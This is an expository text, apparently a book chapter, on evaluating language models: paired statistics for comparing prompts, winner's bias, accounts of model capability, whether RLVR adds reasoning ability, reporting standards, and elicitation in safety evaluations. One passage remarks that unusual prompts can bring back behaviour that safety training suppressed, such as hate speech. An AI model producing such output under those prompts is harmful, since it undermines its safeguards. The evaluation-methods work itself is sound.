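The prompts disagree on 38 questions. In the terms of *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), the new prompt made 26 fixes and 12 breaks. If the prompts were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how surprising the split would then be. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the version with a continuity correction, a small allowance for the fact that counts are whole numbers:

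$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|12-26|-1)^2}{38} \approx 4.45$$

This gives a *p*-value of about 0.035, so equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about 3.5% of the time. When there are fewer than 25 disagreements, *MRI-Eval* (2026) uses an exact test instead, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. The exact test gives 0.034 here.

A tester who treated the scores as coming from two unrelated sets of 200 questions would get a *p*-value of about 0.15 and might discard a useful prompt. That calculation allows for the possibility that the new prompt happened to get easier questions, which can't have happened because both prompts had the same questions. The 162 questions on which the prompts agree show how hard the test is, but not which prompt is better.

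The same point shows up in the standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference as

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two prompts' results on each question. In this example the separate standard errors are about 3.5 and 3.3 points and *r* is about 0.6. Ignoring the correlation gives a standard error of 4.8 points for the difference, while including it gives 3.0. The 95% range for the improvement is then about 1 to 13 points, so the new prompt is probably better, but nobody should promise a gain of seven points.

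*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares three prompts on the same documents and describes an unpaired test on such data as both invalid and less powerful than a paired one. Readers of published results often have to use an unpaired test anyway, because they have only the two totals, not the results for each question.

### How many questions and how many answers

Chance enters a score in two ways, through the choice of questions and through the randomness of the model's answers. If *n* is the number of questions and *K* the number of answers to each, then in Miller's analysis

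$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{V_{\text{questions}} + V_{\text{answers}}/K}{n}$$

Repeating each question reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

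Small tests can therefore reliably detect only large improvements. Using Miller's illustrative figures, a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13.2 points if the model answers each question once, or 7.5 points if it answers each question ten times. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 1,000 questions, even with no randomness in the answers. On the same assumptions, the boiler firm's hundred messages would reliably reveal only differences of at least about 19 points with one answer per message, or 11 points with ten.

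Once each question has an average score instead of a single right or wrong answer, McNemar's test no longer applies, but the paired standard error still does. Treating ten answers to each of 198 questions as 1,980 separate questions would make the result look far too certain. Treating related questions as independent causes the same problem. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for these groups made the standard error three times as large. Five messages from one customer to the boiler firm about the same fault would also belong in one group.

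Temperature controls how much chance goes into picking each token. Miller advises against lowering it to remove randomness from a test unless the model will also run at that lower temperature in use. In one of his examples, on true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75% and makes the results vary more from question to question.

### Picking the best of twenty prompts

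Now suppose someone writes twenty prompts, tries each on 100 questions and reports the best score. If every prompt has a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}$$

Suppose twenty prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each measured score has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal curve lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt will score about 60 + 1.87 × 4.9, or 69%. Its expected score on fresh questions is still 60%.

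The 69% assumes that the prompts' errors are independent, as they would be if each prompt had its own 100 questions. When prompts are tested on the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the best score's lead. If every pair had a correlation of 0.6, as in the example with 200 questions, that lead would be multiplied by √0.4 and the best score would average about 66%. The normal curve also overstates the inflation when scores are close to 100%. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) found an inflation of 2.1 to 2.4 points in three groups of candidates that all scored above 95%, where a normal model predicted 7.6 to 7.9.

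*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in automatic searches for better mathematics and law prompts, using 11 open models. When the winning prompt was scored on questions that had not been used to choose it, its average score was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when the same questions were used for both. Part of this drop may have occurred because splitting the questions left half as many for choosing the winner. The inflation was much smaller than in the example, but many of the gains from the search were small too, so it could still make a prompt that was slightly worse than the default look better.

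The winning prompt can also change from one sample of questions to another. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested 20 prompts on each of three small models, using five random samples of questions. Even with 200 questions per sample, the five samples produced three to five different winners for every model and subject. Du and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from prompts whose scores vary a lot. In their 18 comparisons, this did better than choosing by average score six times, worse four times and the same eight times, so it is no substitute for more questions. The winner changed mostly between prompts of similar quality, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference, so the bigger danger is believing the winner's score.

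### How strict the standard is

Whether a prompt appears to help can depend on the scoring rule. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each GPQA Diamond question 100 times per prompt. They applied three standards, under which a model passed a question if it answered correctly in all 100 attempts, at least 90, or at least 51. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o scored 5, 11 and 22 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and the 5-point difference was not statistically significant. The 25% baseline is harsh, because someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row.

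The standard prompt included a line telling the model how to format its answer. Removing that line lowered the share of questions GPT-4o got right every time by 8.6 points, and GPT-4o-mini's by 12.1. Under the majority standard, GPT-4o's score fell by 1.5 points and GPT-4o-mini's rose by 1.5, and chance could easily explain both changes. The line seems to have made answers more consistent without making more of them right. It may also have made them easier to read, which would matter under the strictest standard, where one unreadable answer out of 100 fails a question.

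Meincke and colleagues also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". The change of tone moved GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Over all 198 questions, the effects nearly cancelled out. Someone who tested only one of those two questions could have wrongly concluded that politeness generally improves or reduces accuracy.

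GPT-4o-mini scored 6.6 points higher with "Please" under the majority standard (*p* = 0.006). But this was one of 36 comparisons between prompts. A common correction for chance findings multiplies each *p*-value by the number of comparisons, which raises this one to about 0.2.

### Mathematics tests with thirty questions

Small mathematics competitions are popular tests of reasoning, and their results are very noisy. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random draws. Scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points between runs, most of all on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions. Other settings that reports often leave out also made a difference:

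| What changed | Largest effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which restricts sampling to the likeliest tokens | Up to 8 points |
| The computers that ran the model | Up to 8 points |

Instruction-tuned models did worse when the question came without the chat template, the fixed layout of user and assistant turns they had learned in training.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published methods for training models to reason better, using the same conditions for each. The developers of one method, OpenRS, had reported gains of 10–15%. In the retest, its three versions scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from, a difference well within the variation between runs. Some gains did hold up. DeepScaleR, for example, reached 37.0%. Comparing prompts on the same 30 questions would be just as noisy as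 comparing these training methods. For tests this small, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend doing at least ten runs and reporting both the average and the spread.

### Scoring a model over many prompts

A comparison between models also depends on the prompt they share. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested up to 16 models on 25 tasks, using about 175 to 240 correct wordings of the instructions for each task. Wording made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the tasks. On 15, two of the wordings ranked the models in mostly opposite orders, and on one task a model called T0pp came first with one wording and ninth with another. These are extreme cases from more than 15,000 possible pairs of wordings per task, and each wording was tested on only 100 questions.

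They propose three scores for different purposes. A firm that will build one fixed prompt into its product needs a model's best score over the wordings, checked on new questions. A developer describing a new model should give the average. For a chatbot, whose users write their own prompts, they combine the two:

$$\text{combined score} = \text{best} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\bigr)$$

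On a rhyming task, the model Falcon-Instruct 7B scored 74% with the best prompt wording but averaged only 17% across all the wordings tested. The gap between the two is 0.57, so its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 32%.

Running every wording of a prompt on every question takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) try each wording on only a few questions, then fit a statistical model that estimates how well each wording works and how hard each question is. They use these estimates to predict the missing results. On MMLU, this method estimated the spread of scores over 100 wordings with only as many evaluations as it takes to run two wordings in full. They interpret the middle of the spread as typical performance, the top 5% as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the bottom 5% as what a novice might get.

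Differences between prompts matter more when the scores being compared are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, tested 15 models with three prompts. On one measure, more specific prompts raised the average score by 0.028, while the best and worst models were 0.121 apart. Some models moved by as many as ten places, but mostly in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, and the strongest and weakest groups stayed the same. Unequal effort can also distort a close comparison. In tests of models that turn text into embeddings, *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found that a single developer who tuned its own prompt could move the rankings by several positions. The same applies to comparing two prompts on one model, so a prompt revised twenty times needs to be compared with one that has had similar care.

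### False gains and how to check for them

Better formatting can look like better reasoning. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 prompt templates on seven models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when a program picked the answer option with the highest probability. When another model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many of their tasks, so some of the differences they found may also come from the scoring method.

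Scoring accounts for only part of the sensitivity to prompts. When people checked a sample of GPQA Diamond answers, they gave the same verdict under all 12 templates on only 52% of the questions. A carefully written scoring program for mathematics was about as stable as a model judge, so a model judge isn't essential. The simplest check is to read the answers to the questions that were scored differently under two prompts, which means reading 38 pairs in the example with 200 questions.

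Test questions that the model saw in training can also mislead. They raise the scores of both prompts, but not always equally, because a prompt that resembles the published version may help the model recall the answer. Mizrahi and colleagues cite evidence that models do better on instructions they saw in training than on new wordings. To check, testers can repeat the comparison on questions written after the model's training ended, or change the names and numbers in the old ones. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, a training method called LIMR raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%, but on the newer AIME 2025 the score went from 8.7% to 7.8%. This may reflect methods tuned to the older test more than memorised questions, but testing on newer questions detects both problems.

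Examples leak answers when the prompt contains a test question or a close copy of one. The boiler firm could easily put one message from a customer in the prompt and a follow-up about the same fault in the test. Software that retrieves the examples most similar to each question makes such leaks more likely, because it will find any copy in its collection. Examples can also leak answers more subtly by sharing a pattern with the test, such as the correct option always being B. Testers can find and remove overlaps, shuffle the answer options and then check whether the prompt still improves the results.

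Length limits produce false gains when they cut off one prompt's reasoning more often than the other's. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that answers close to their limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. A prompt that asks for brief reasoning can then score higher just because the model finishes more of its answers, while a request for careful steps may look harmful. Testers should raise the limit until hardly any answers reach it and run the comparison again. If the product will have a tight limit, the prompt that fits within it is the better choice, but its higher score is weak evidence that it leads to better reasoning.

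## Judging what a model can do from its scores

Suppose a model gets the boiler firm's bills wrong when it answers at once and right when prompted to work in steps. The correct bills show that it can work them out in that configuration, meaning with that prompt, those settings and any tools it had. One such configuration is enough to show that the model can do the task, provided it does so reliably. The wrong bills show only that it couldn't do the task with the other prompt. To conclude that it can't do the task at all, we would have to rule out every configuration, including those nobody has tried.

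Several failures are stronger evidence than one that a model lacks an ability, provided the prompts differ enough. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability, and that a reasonable prompt would miss it 40% of the time if it does. One failure lowers the probability from 50% to 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. Failures with five prompts that go wrong independently lower it to about 1%, since 0.4⁵ is about 0.01. But five rewordings of a request for a direct answer could all fail for the same reason, and then the last four add almost no evidence. Before concluding that a model can't do something, a tester should therefore try changes that often matter a great deal, such as letting it write out steps, as well as new wordings.

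### When the prompt does part of the work

A success can also be weaker evidence of a capability than it seems, because the prompt may contain part of the solution. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a simple example in which a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add. In another version, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to pick 57.

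Real prompts are rarely so blatant. The boiler firm's billing prompt gives the charge for each quarter-hour or part of one, which is information the model needs and couldn't work out. The model still has to work out that 100 minutes counts as seven quarter-hours. If the firm put that in the prompt too, it would be doing the hardest step of the bill for the model. A worked example about another 100-minute visit would give away the same step less obviously.

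A tester can check for this by changing the question and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. If the question becomes 24 + 34, a model that is adding will answer 58, while one that is following the instruction will still answer 57. Similarly, the firm can run its prompt on visits of 50 or 130 minutes. Testers can also use new questions to detect memorised answers. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding by Kıcıman and colleagues that GPT-4 had largely memorised a published set of cause-and-effect pairs, which made its score on that set poor evidence of causal reasoning.

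A model can also get help after it answers. If it makes 100 attempts at a task, a person can judge which one is correct. For computer code, a program can do this by running tests. The model and the checker together can then do the task even if the model alone is unreliable, so a claim about the model's success should mention the checker.

### What it means to have a capability

When a model's score changes with the prompt, it isn't obvious what it means to say that the model can do the task. In the cup game that Cohen and Mooney gave to models, seven models did about as well as guessing when they answered directly after ten swaps, but several of them scored nearly 100% when they wrote out steps. Their weights were the same both times, so it is unclear whether they had the ability all along.

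Harding and Sharadin start from an old idea in philosophy, that people can do something if they would succeed when they tried. On their account, a model can do a task if there is some set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as being directed at that task. They call this "trying" but don't assume that models have intentions. Their test has two parts. The output should change when something relevant changes, such as a number in a sum, and it should stay the same when only the wording does. If a model is told to output 57, its output fails the first part, and a random number fails the second. A tester discards the outputs that fail and checks how often the rest are correct.

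This account explains refusals well. Safety training may make a model much less likely to try to write hate speech without making it any less able to, which would explain why unusual prompts can bring the behaviour back. The account also suggests that the two prompting techniques help in different ways. Harding and Sharadin argue that solved examples get a model to try the intended task, much as in the task-recognition account, while a chain of thought makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying.

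Harding and Sharadin's account implies that the models had the ability in the cup game, because a model only needs to succeed reliably under one set of conditions. The division of labour is less convincing. In Lee's similar test with five items, Qwen3.8-27B typically copied the latest event when it answered without steps. Such an answer would stay the same if an earlier event changed, so by Harding and Sharadin's own test the model wasn't trying to track the items. Asking for steps had changed both which task the model attempted and how well it performed.

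A second account separates competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when asked to show it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) draws the distinction from linguistics and the study of children. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees' vocal tracts are unsuited to English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but did not learn the grammar.

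Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for similar obstacles in language models, which they call task demands. These are difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. For word prediction, they compared reading off the probability a model gave to the last word of a passage with asking the model in a prompt which word was likely to come next. The second method also requires the model to understand a question about prediction. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the model choose between given answers with having it write its own.

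Across 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion weights, the more demanding method generally produced lower scores, and the gap tended to be wider in smaller models. The link between the gap and model size was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested, though only just for grammar (*p* = 0.046). When one model was tested at different points in its training, its abilities also showed up earlier with the less demanding method. Failure on a demanding test is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model is small.

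On the competence account, the models in the cup game had learned how a swap works but could not apply the rule ten times in one pass, like a person who can multiply but needs paper for long numbers. That explains why written steps helped so much. But the models probably did not already contain the ball's final position, because the written steps did some of the serial computation needed to find it. Hu and Frank's less demanding methods would probably not have helped, since comparing the models' probabilities for the three cups would only have revealed a guess. The fruit maps that Matsutani and colleagues studied are a clearer case of hidden competence, because a probe could find the map inside the model whether or not the model used it.

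The account also depends on which limits count as superficial. Poor lighting is a superficial limit on someone's ability to spot a forged vase. But a fixed number of layers is a permanent feature of a model, so someone could just as reasonably say that the model can't track ten swaps without writing out the intermediate steps.

On the third account, a capability belongs to a model and a configuration together. "This model can track ten swaps" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the configuration, just as "water boils at 90°C" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the pressure. On this view, the scores with and without steps are both correct, and there is no further fact about the model's true level. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) applies this view to published research, arguing that a capability claim describes only a testing configuration if it doesn't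 say how the testers elicited the capability. Harding and Sharadin lend the view some support by accepting that even the boundary of "the model" is largely a convention. They treat the sampling method, hidden system prompts and content filters as conditions around the model, but allow that anything testers always hold fixed could count as part of it.

Taken strictly, this account gives a model a separate capability for every prompt, so it offers no reason to expect a result from one prompt to carry over to another. Results often do carry over, and competence is a natural explanation. In a workable version, evaluators choose the configurations that matter for a decision, such as everything a paying customer can set, and report the typical and best scores among them. This is the safest of the three accounts for reading published scores, because it credits a model only with what the test measured.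 It still needs something like Harding and Sharadin's test to rule out answers that are right by accident.

### Verdicts that changed with the prompt

Researchers have several times reported a limit on what models could do, or a ranking of models, that depended on how they had prompted the models. Hundreds of researchers assembled BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, to find the limits of language models. In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues picked out 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, and called them BIG-Bench Hard. Earlier tests had used solved examples that gave the answers without the steps. When Suzgun and colleagues added written steps to the examples, the number of tasks on which the model beat the average rater rose from 6 to 10 for PaLM and from 5 to 17 for OpenAI's Codex. Many of the tasks that had seemed beyond the models were ones they could do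 if they wrote out the steps first.

A ranking can turn on the prompt as well. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported that the model was the first to beat human experts on MMLU, with 90.0% against their 89.8%. The announcement set this beside 86.4% for GPT-4, but the two models had answered under different conditions. Google's technical report gave both results for both models:

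| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Chain of thought, 32 samples | 90.0% | 87.3% |

The second method used the most common of 32 answers if enough of them agreed, and otherwise used the model's single greedy answer. GPT-4 led under the first method and Gemini under the second. Someone who wanted quick, cheap answers therefore had reason to prefer GPT-4, and someone willing to pay for 32 samples had reason to prefer Gemini, but the announcement's comparison didn't match either situation.

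Using the same prompt for every model doesn't fully solve this problem, because a prompt may suit one model better than another. Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best, and excluding any in which its output isn't an attempt at the task. HELM, a large benchmark project, kept prompts the same on the grounds that prompts are part of how users behave. Both choices are reasonable. The first measures the best each model can do, provided the testers work equally hard on all of them, and the second measures what a user gets without tuning the prompt.

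Prompting has also shaped a debate about whether models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In a 2022 paper, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 97% in successive models, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 74%. Partial credit for each digit would show steady progress instead of a sudden jump.

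Sheng Lu and colleagues offered another explanation the same year. In more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, they found few emergent abilities without solved examples or instruction tuning, and concluded that most such abilities were really in-context learning. This assumes that a base model's zero-shot score shows its true ability. Hu and Frank's results give reason to doubt that, because the model must also work out what a bare prompt asks for, which is hardest for small models. Hu and Frank conclude more modestly that the size at which an ability appears depends on the test as well as the model.

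Comparisons with people can be just as uneven. Earlier researchers had reported that people beat language models at sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "holds" has to agree with "man" and not with either plural noun. But the people had received instructions and a lot of training, while the models had received only the sentences. In 2022, Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with much less content than the people's training, and the models did better than the people had. They also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people. His reanalysis of the earlier data suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences before they had practised, so the original comparison had partly measured the effect of practice.

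### Whether reasoning training adds ability

Reasoning models score far higher than the base models they were trained from. Reinforcement learning could produce that gain by teaching a model new abilities or by making it more reliable at what it could already do. If the gain comes mostly from reliability, a base model's ordinary score badly understates what it can do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. They used a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

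$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set. Training raises that chance to 80% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other half.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts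 fell.

With so many attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one sound chain of thought. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written reasoning, did add ability in their tests, where the distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts.

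They gave the base models no solved examples, so that examples couldn't affect the reasoning. Without examples, base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers, so some of the trained models' lead on the first attempt may come from format. Decisions about examples can change scores a lot. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developers' report on a newer base model, reports that scores on MATH-500 generally rose when the examples contained longer solutions. On harder problems, examples could restrict how long the models reasoned, so the developers left the examples out and counted successes over many attempts.

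*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) changes only how software draws answers from a model. Its method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescales the results, so that likely answers become likelier still. Lowering the temperature does this one token at a time, which can lead to different choices. Suppose an answer can begin with opening A, which leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, or opening B, which leads to three answers with 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of the openings gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so lowering the temperature favours B. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so the paper's method favours A. The method therefore favours an opening that leads to one likely answer over an opening that leads to many less likely ones.

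No computer could list every possible answer, so the software approximates. It takes a draft, picks a random point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probability the model assigns to each version. It repeats this many times as the answer grows. On benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, this method nearly matched reinforcement learning and sometimes beat it, without changing the model's weights. But it needs extra computation for every question, whereas a developer trains a model once.

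*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can reason about as well as its trained counterpart if the researchers choose the first two tokens of its answer. This works the same way as the prompt "Let's think step by step", but uses only two tokens. The result is strong evidence that base models can often reason well but seldom start to on their own.

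Other researchers dispute the claim that training adds nothing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind of training that Yue and colleagues studied, instead of relying on the total solved. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others became unsolvable, so a falling total could hide real gains. When the researchers trained the model only on problems that it had got wrong in all eight sampled attempts, it solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on hard problems extends what a model can solve but makes it forget easier ones.

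*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the problems most at risk are those the base model rarely solves. Part of the reason is that if a model succeeds on 0.5% of attempts, a batch of eight contains a success only about 4% of the time, so training seldom has a correct answer to reinforce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows that rewarding partial progress can help. A small Qwen model produced a certain film quotation about 0.5% of the time, and ordinary rewards failed to teach it the quotation. When training also rewarded partial progress, its success rate rose to nearly 50%.

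They present this as a challenge to Yue and colleagues, but it is weaker than it looks. At 0.5% per attempt, the base model had about a 72% chance of producing the quotation at least once in 256 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it could probably do so already. The experiment does show that training can turn a very rare success into a fairly dependable one.

The two sides also interpret similar results differently. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with about a billion weights through training on GSM8K. The model's accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge before this training. The 94.5% fairly supports that reading, but by the measure Yue and colleagues used, the 2.4-point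 rise would count as a small expansion in the range of problems the model can solve.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces full solutions, training can amplify them. If it has mastered each skill but can't combine them, or lacks some of the skills, it needs a different kind of training. Qu explored this with artificial tasks on three small models, so the framework is not yet established, but it is promising and fits the conflicting findings.

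Much of the remaining disagreement is about how often a model must succeed before people say it can do something. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that outputs tokens at random. Given enough attempts, it would write any proof, but nobody would call it a mathematician. Yue and colleagues accept this but reply that base models succeed within a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. Success within that many attempts matters to someone who can check answers automatically or who worries about a single dangerous success, but much less to the boiler firm, which sends each bill once. For the firm, a rise from 10% to 80% on the first attempt is in practice a new ability. The experiments on models of published size used models with at most 32 billion weights, so they can't show what much longer training adds to the leading models.

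### How papers report their tests

Readers can weigh these possibilities only if a paper describes its configuration, and most papers don't describe it fully. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 studies published from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other applied fields. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested. The odds of an abstract doing this rose by about 23% a year.

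Of the papers with readable full text that tested a model capable of reasoning, only 21.2% (111 of 524) disclosed whether reasoning was on. In abstracts, the figure was 2.2%. Long-established details were reported more often, with about 72% of the full texts describing the prompting strategy. Only 5.6% of those that tested a model capable of using tools disclosed whether it had any. Just 1.2% gave every configuration detail that applied to them.

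The models were often old as well. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far they trailed the best public model at the time of the test on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers didn't give a test date, so the researchers usually assumed that the tests were run 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median gap was only 3.5 points. We can therefore be much more certain that the tested models were behind than of how far behind they were.

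The audit found no significant difference in strength between the models tested in papers with negative conclusions and those tested in papers with positive ones. It can't show that any particular conclusion is wrong, because nobody reran the tests with better models or prompts. A language model extracted the data from the papers, and the two researchers checked a sample by hand.

Gringras and Salahshoor use an imaginary study to show how a claim can become too broad. In the study, GPT-4o mini, with no reasoning, tools or web search, does badly at diagnosis. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Each version drops a qualification that the result depends on. As a remedy, they propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting standard that journals could add to their existing guidelines. It focuses on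 details such as the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode and tools.

### A checklist for capability claims

Both writers and readers of capability claims can use the table. If there is a gap, the claim may still be true, but the explanation in the last column hasn't been ruled out.

| Item | What the writer should state | What the reader should consider if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
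| Model | Its exact version and the date of the test | The model may be old, or the cheap member of its family |
| Thinking | Whether it was on, at what effort and with what token limit | The model may have had to answer at once, or run out of room |
| Prompt | The full text, including examples and any system prompt | A failure may come from one poor prompt |
| Help | Any tools, checking programs or people who chose between answers | Part of a success may belong to them |
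| Attempts | How many the model had, and how the testers combined them | The score may be the best of many |
| Scoring | The rule, and how many answers the scoring program couldn't read | Wrong formatting may have counted as wrong answers |
| Search | How many prompts the testers tried, and on which questions | The winning score may be partly luck |
| Rivals | What instructions, examples and practice each model or person received | The comparison may measure unequal preparation |
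| If it succeeded | Whether it also succeeds on new questions with the same prompt | The prompt or the training data may have contained the answers |
| If it failed | Which changes the testers tried, including written steps | Another configuration may succeed |
| Scope | The model and configuration that the conclusion covers | A result about one set-up may have become a claim about "AI" |

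## Deciding how much prompting effort a safety evaluation needs

The boiler firm only needs to know how well a model does with the firm's own prompt, but a developer preparing to release a model has to find out what anyone else could get it to do. Leading developers therefore test whether a new model could give someone substantial help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test recorded and what better elicitation would have reached.

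A safety evaluation does more damage when it underestimates a model's capabilities than when it overestimates them. An underestimate may let people get hold of a dangerous model, and a developer that has published the weights can't take them back. An overestimate may lead the developer to delay a release or add safeguards that nobody needed.

Users also keep finding better prompts after a model's release. For example, chain-of-thought prompting came 20 months after GPT-3, so GPT-3's first testers had no published version of it to try. Davidson and colleagues studied such improvements and estimated that each had a one-off cost of less than 10% of the cost of the model's main training, and often less than 0.1%. Many more people can therefore develop an improvement than can train a model, and an evaluator has to allow for techniques that don't exist yet.

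### Whose efforts the test should match

No evaluator can imitate every future user, so the first step is to decide which users matter and what resources they have. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the AI Act, explicitly requires this. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says developers who sign the code must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each risk scenario.

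The code doesn't specify a budget for those people, but its security rules do for one group of attackers that developers must defend against. This group is comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. An evaluator could describe the people who might misuse a model in similar detail, including whether they can access its weights or only a chat window.

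The budget matters because it determines how many times someone can try. Suppose a tester runs a task 50 times and the model fails every time. A model with a 6% chance of success per attempt would still fail all 50 times in about 5% of such tests, so the result can't rule out a success rate close to 6%. At a 6% success rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts and could tell when one had worked would have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once.

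### From failed runs to an estimate

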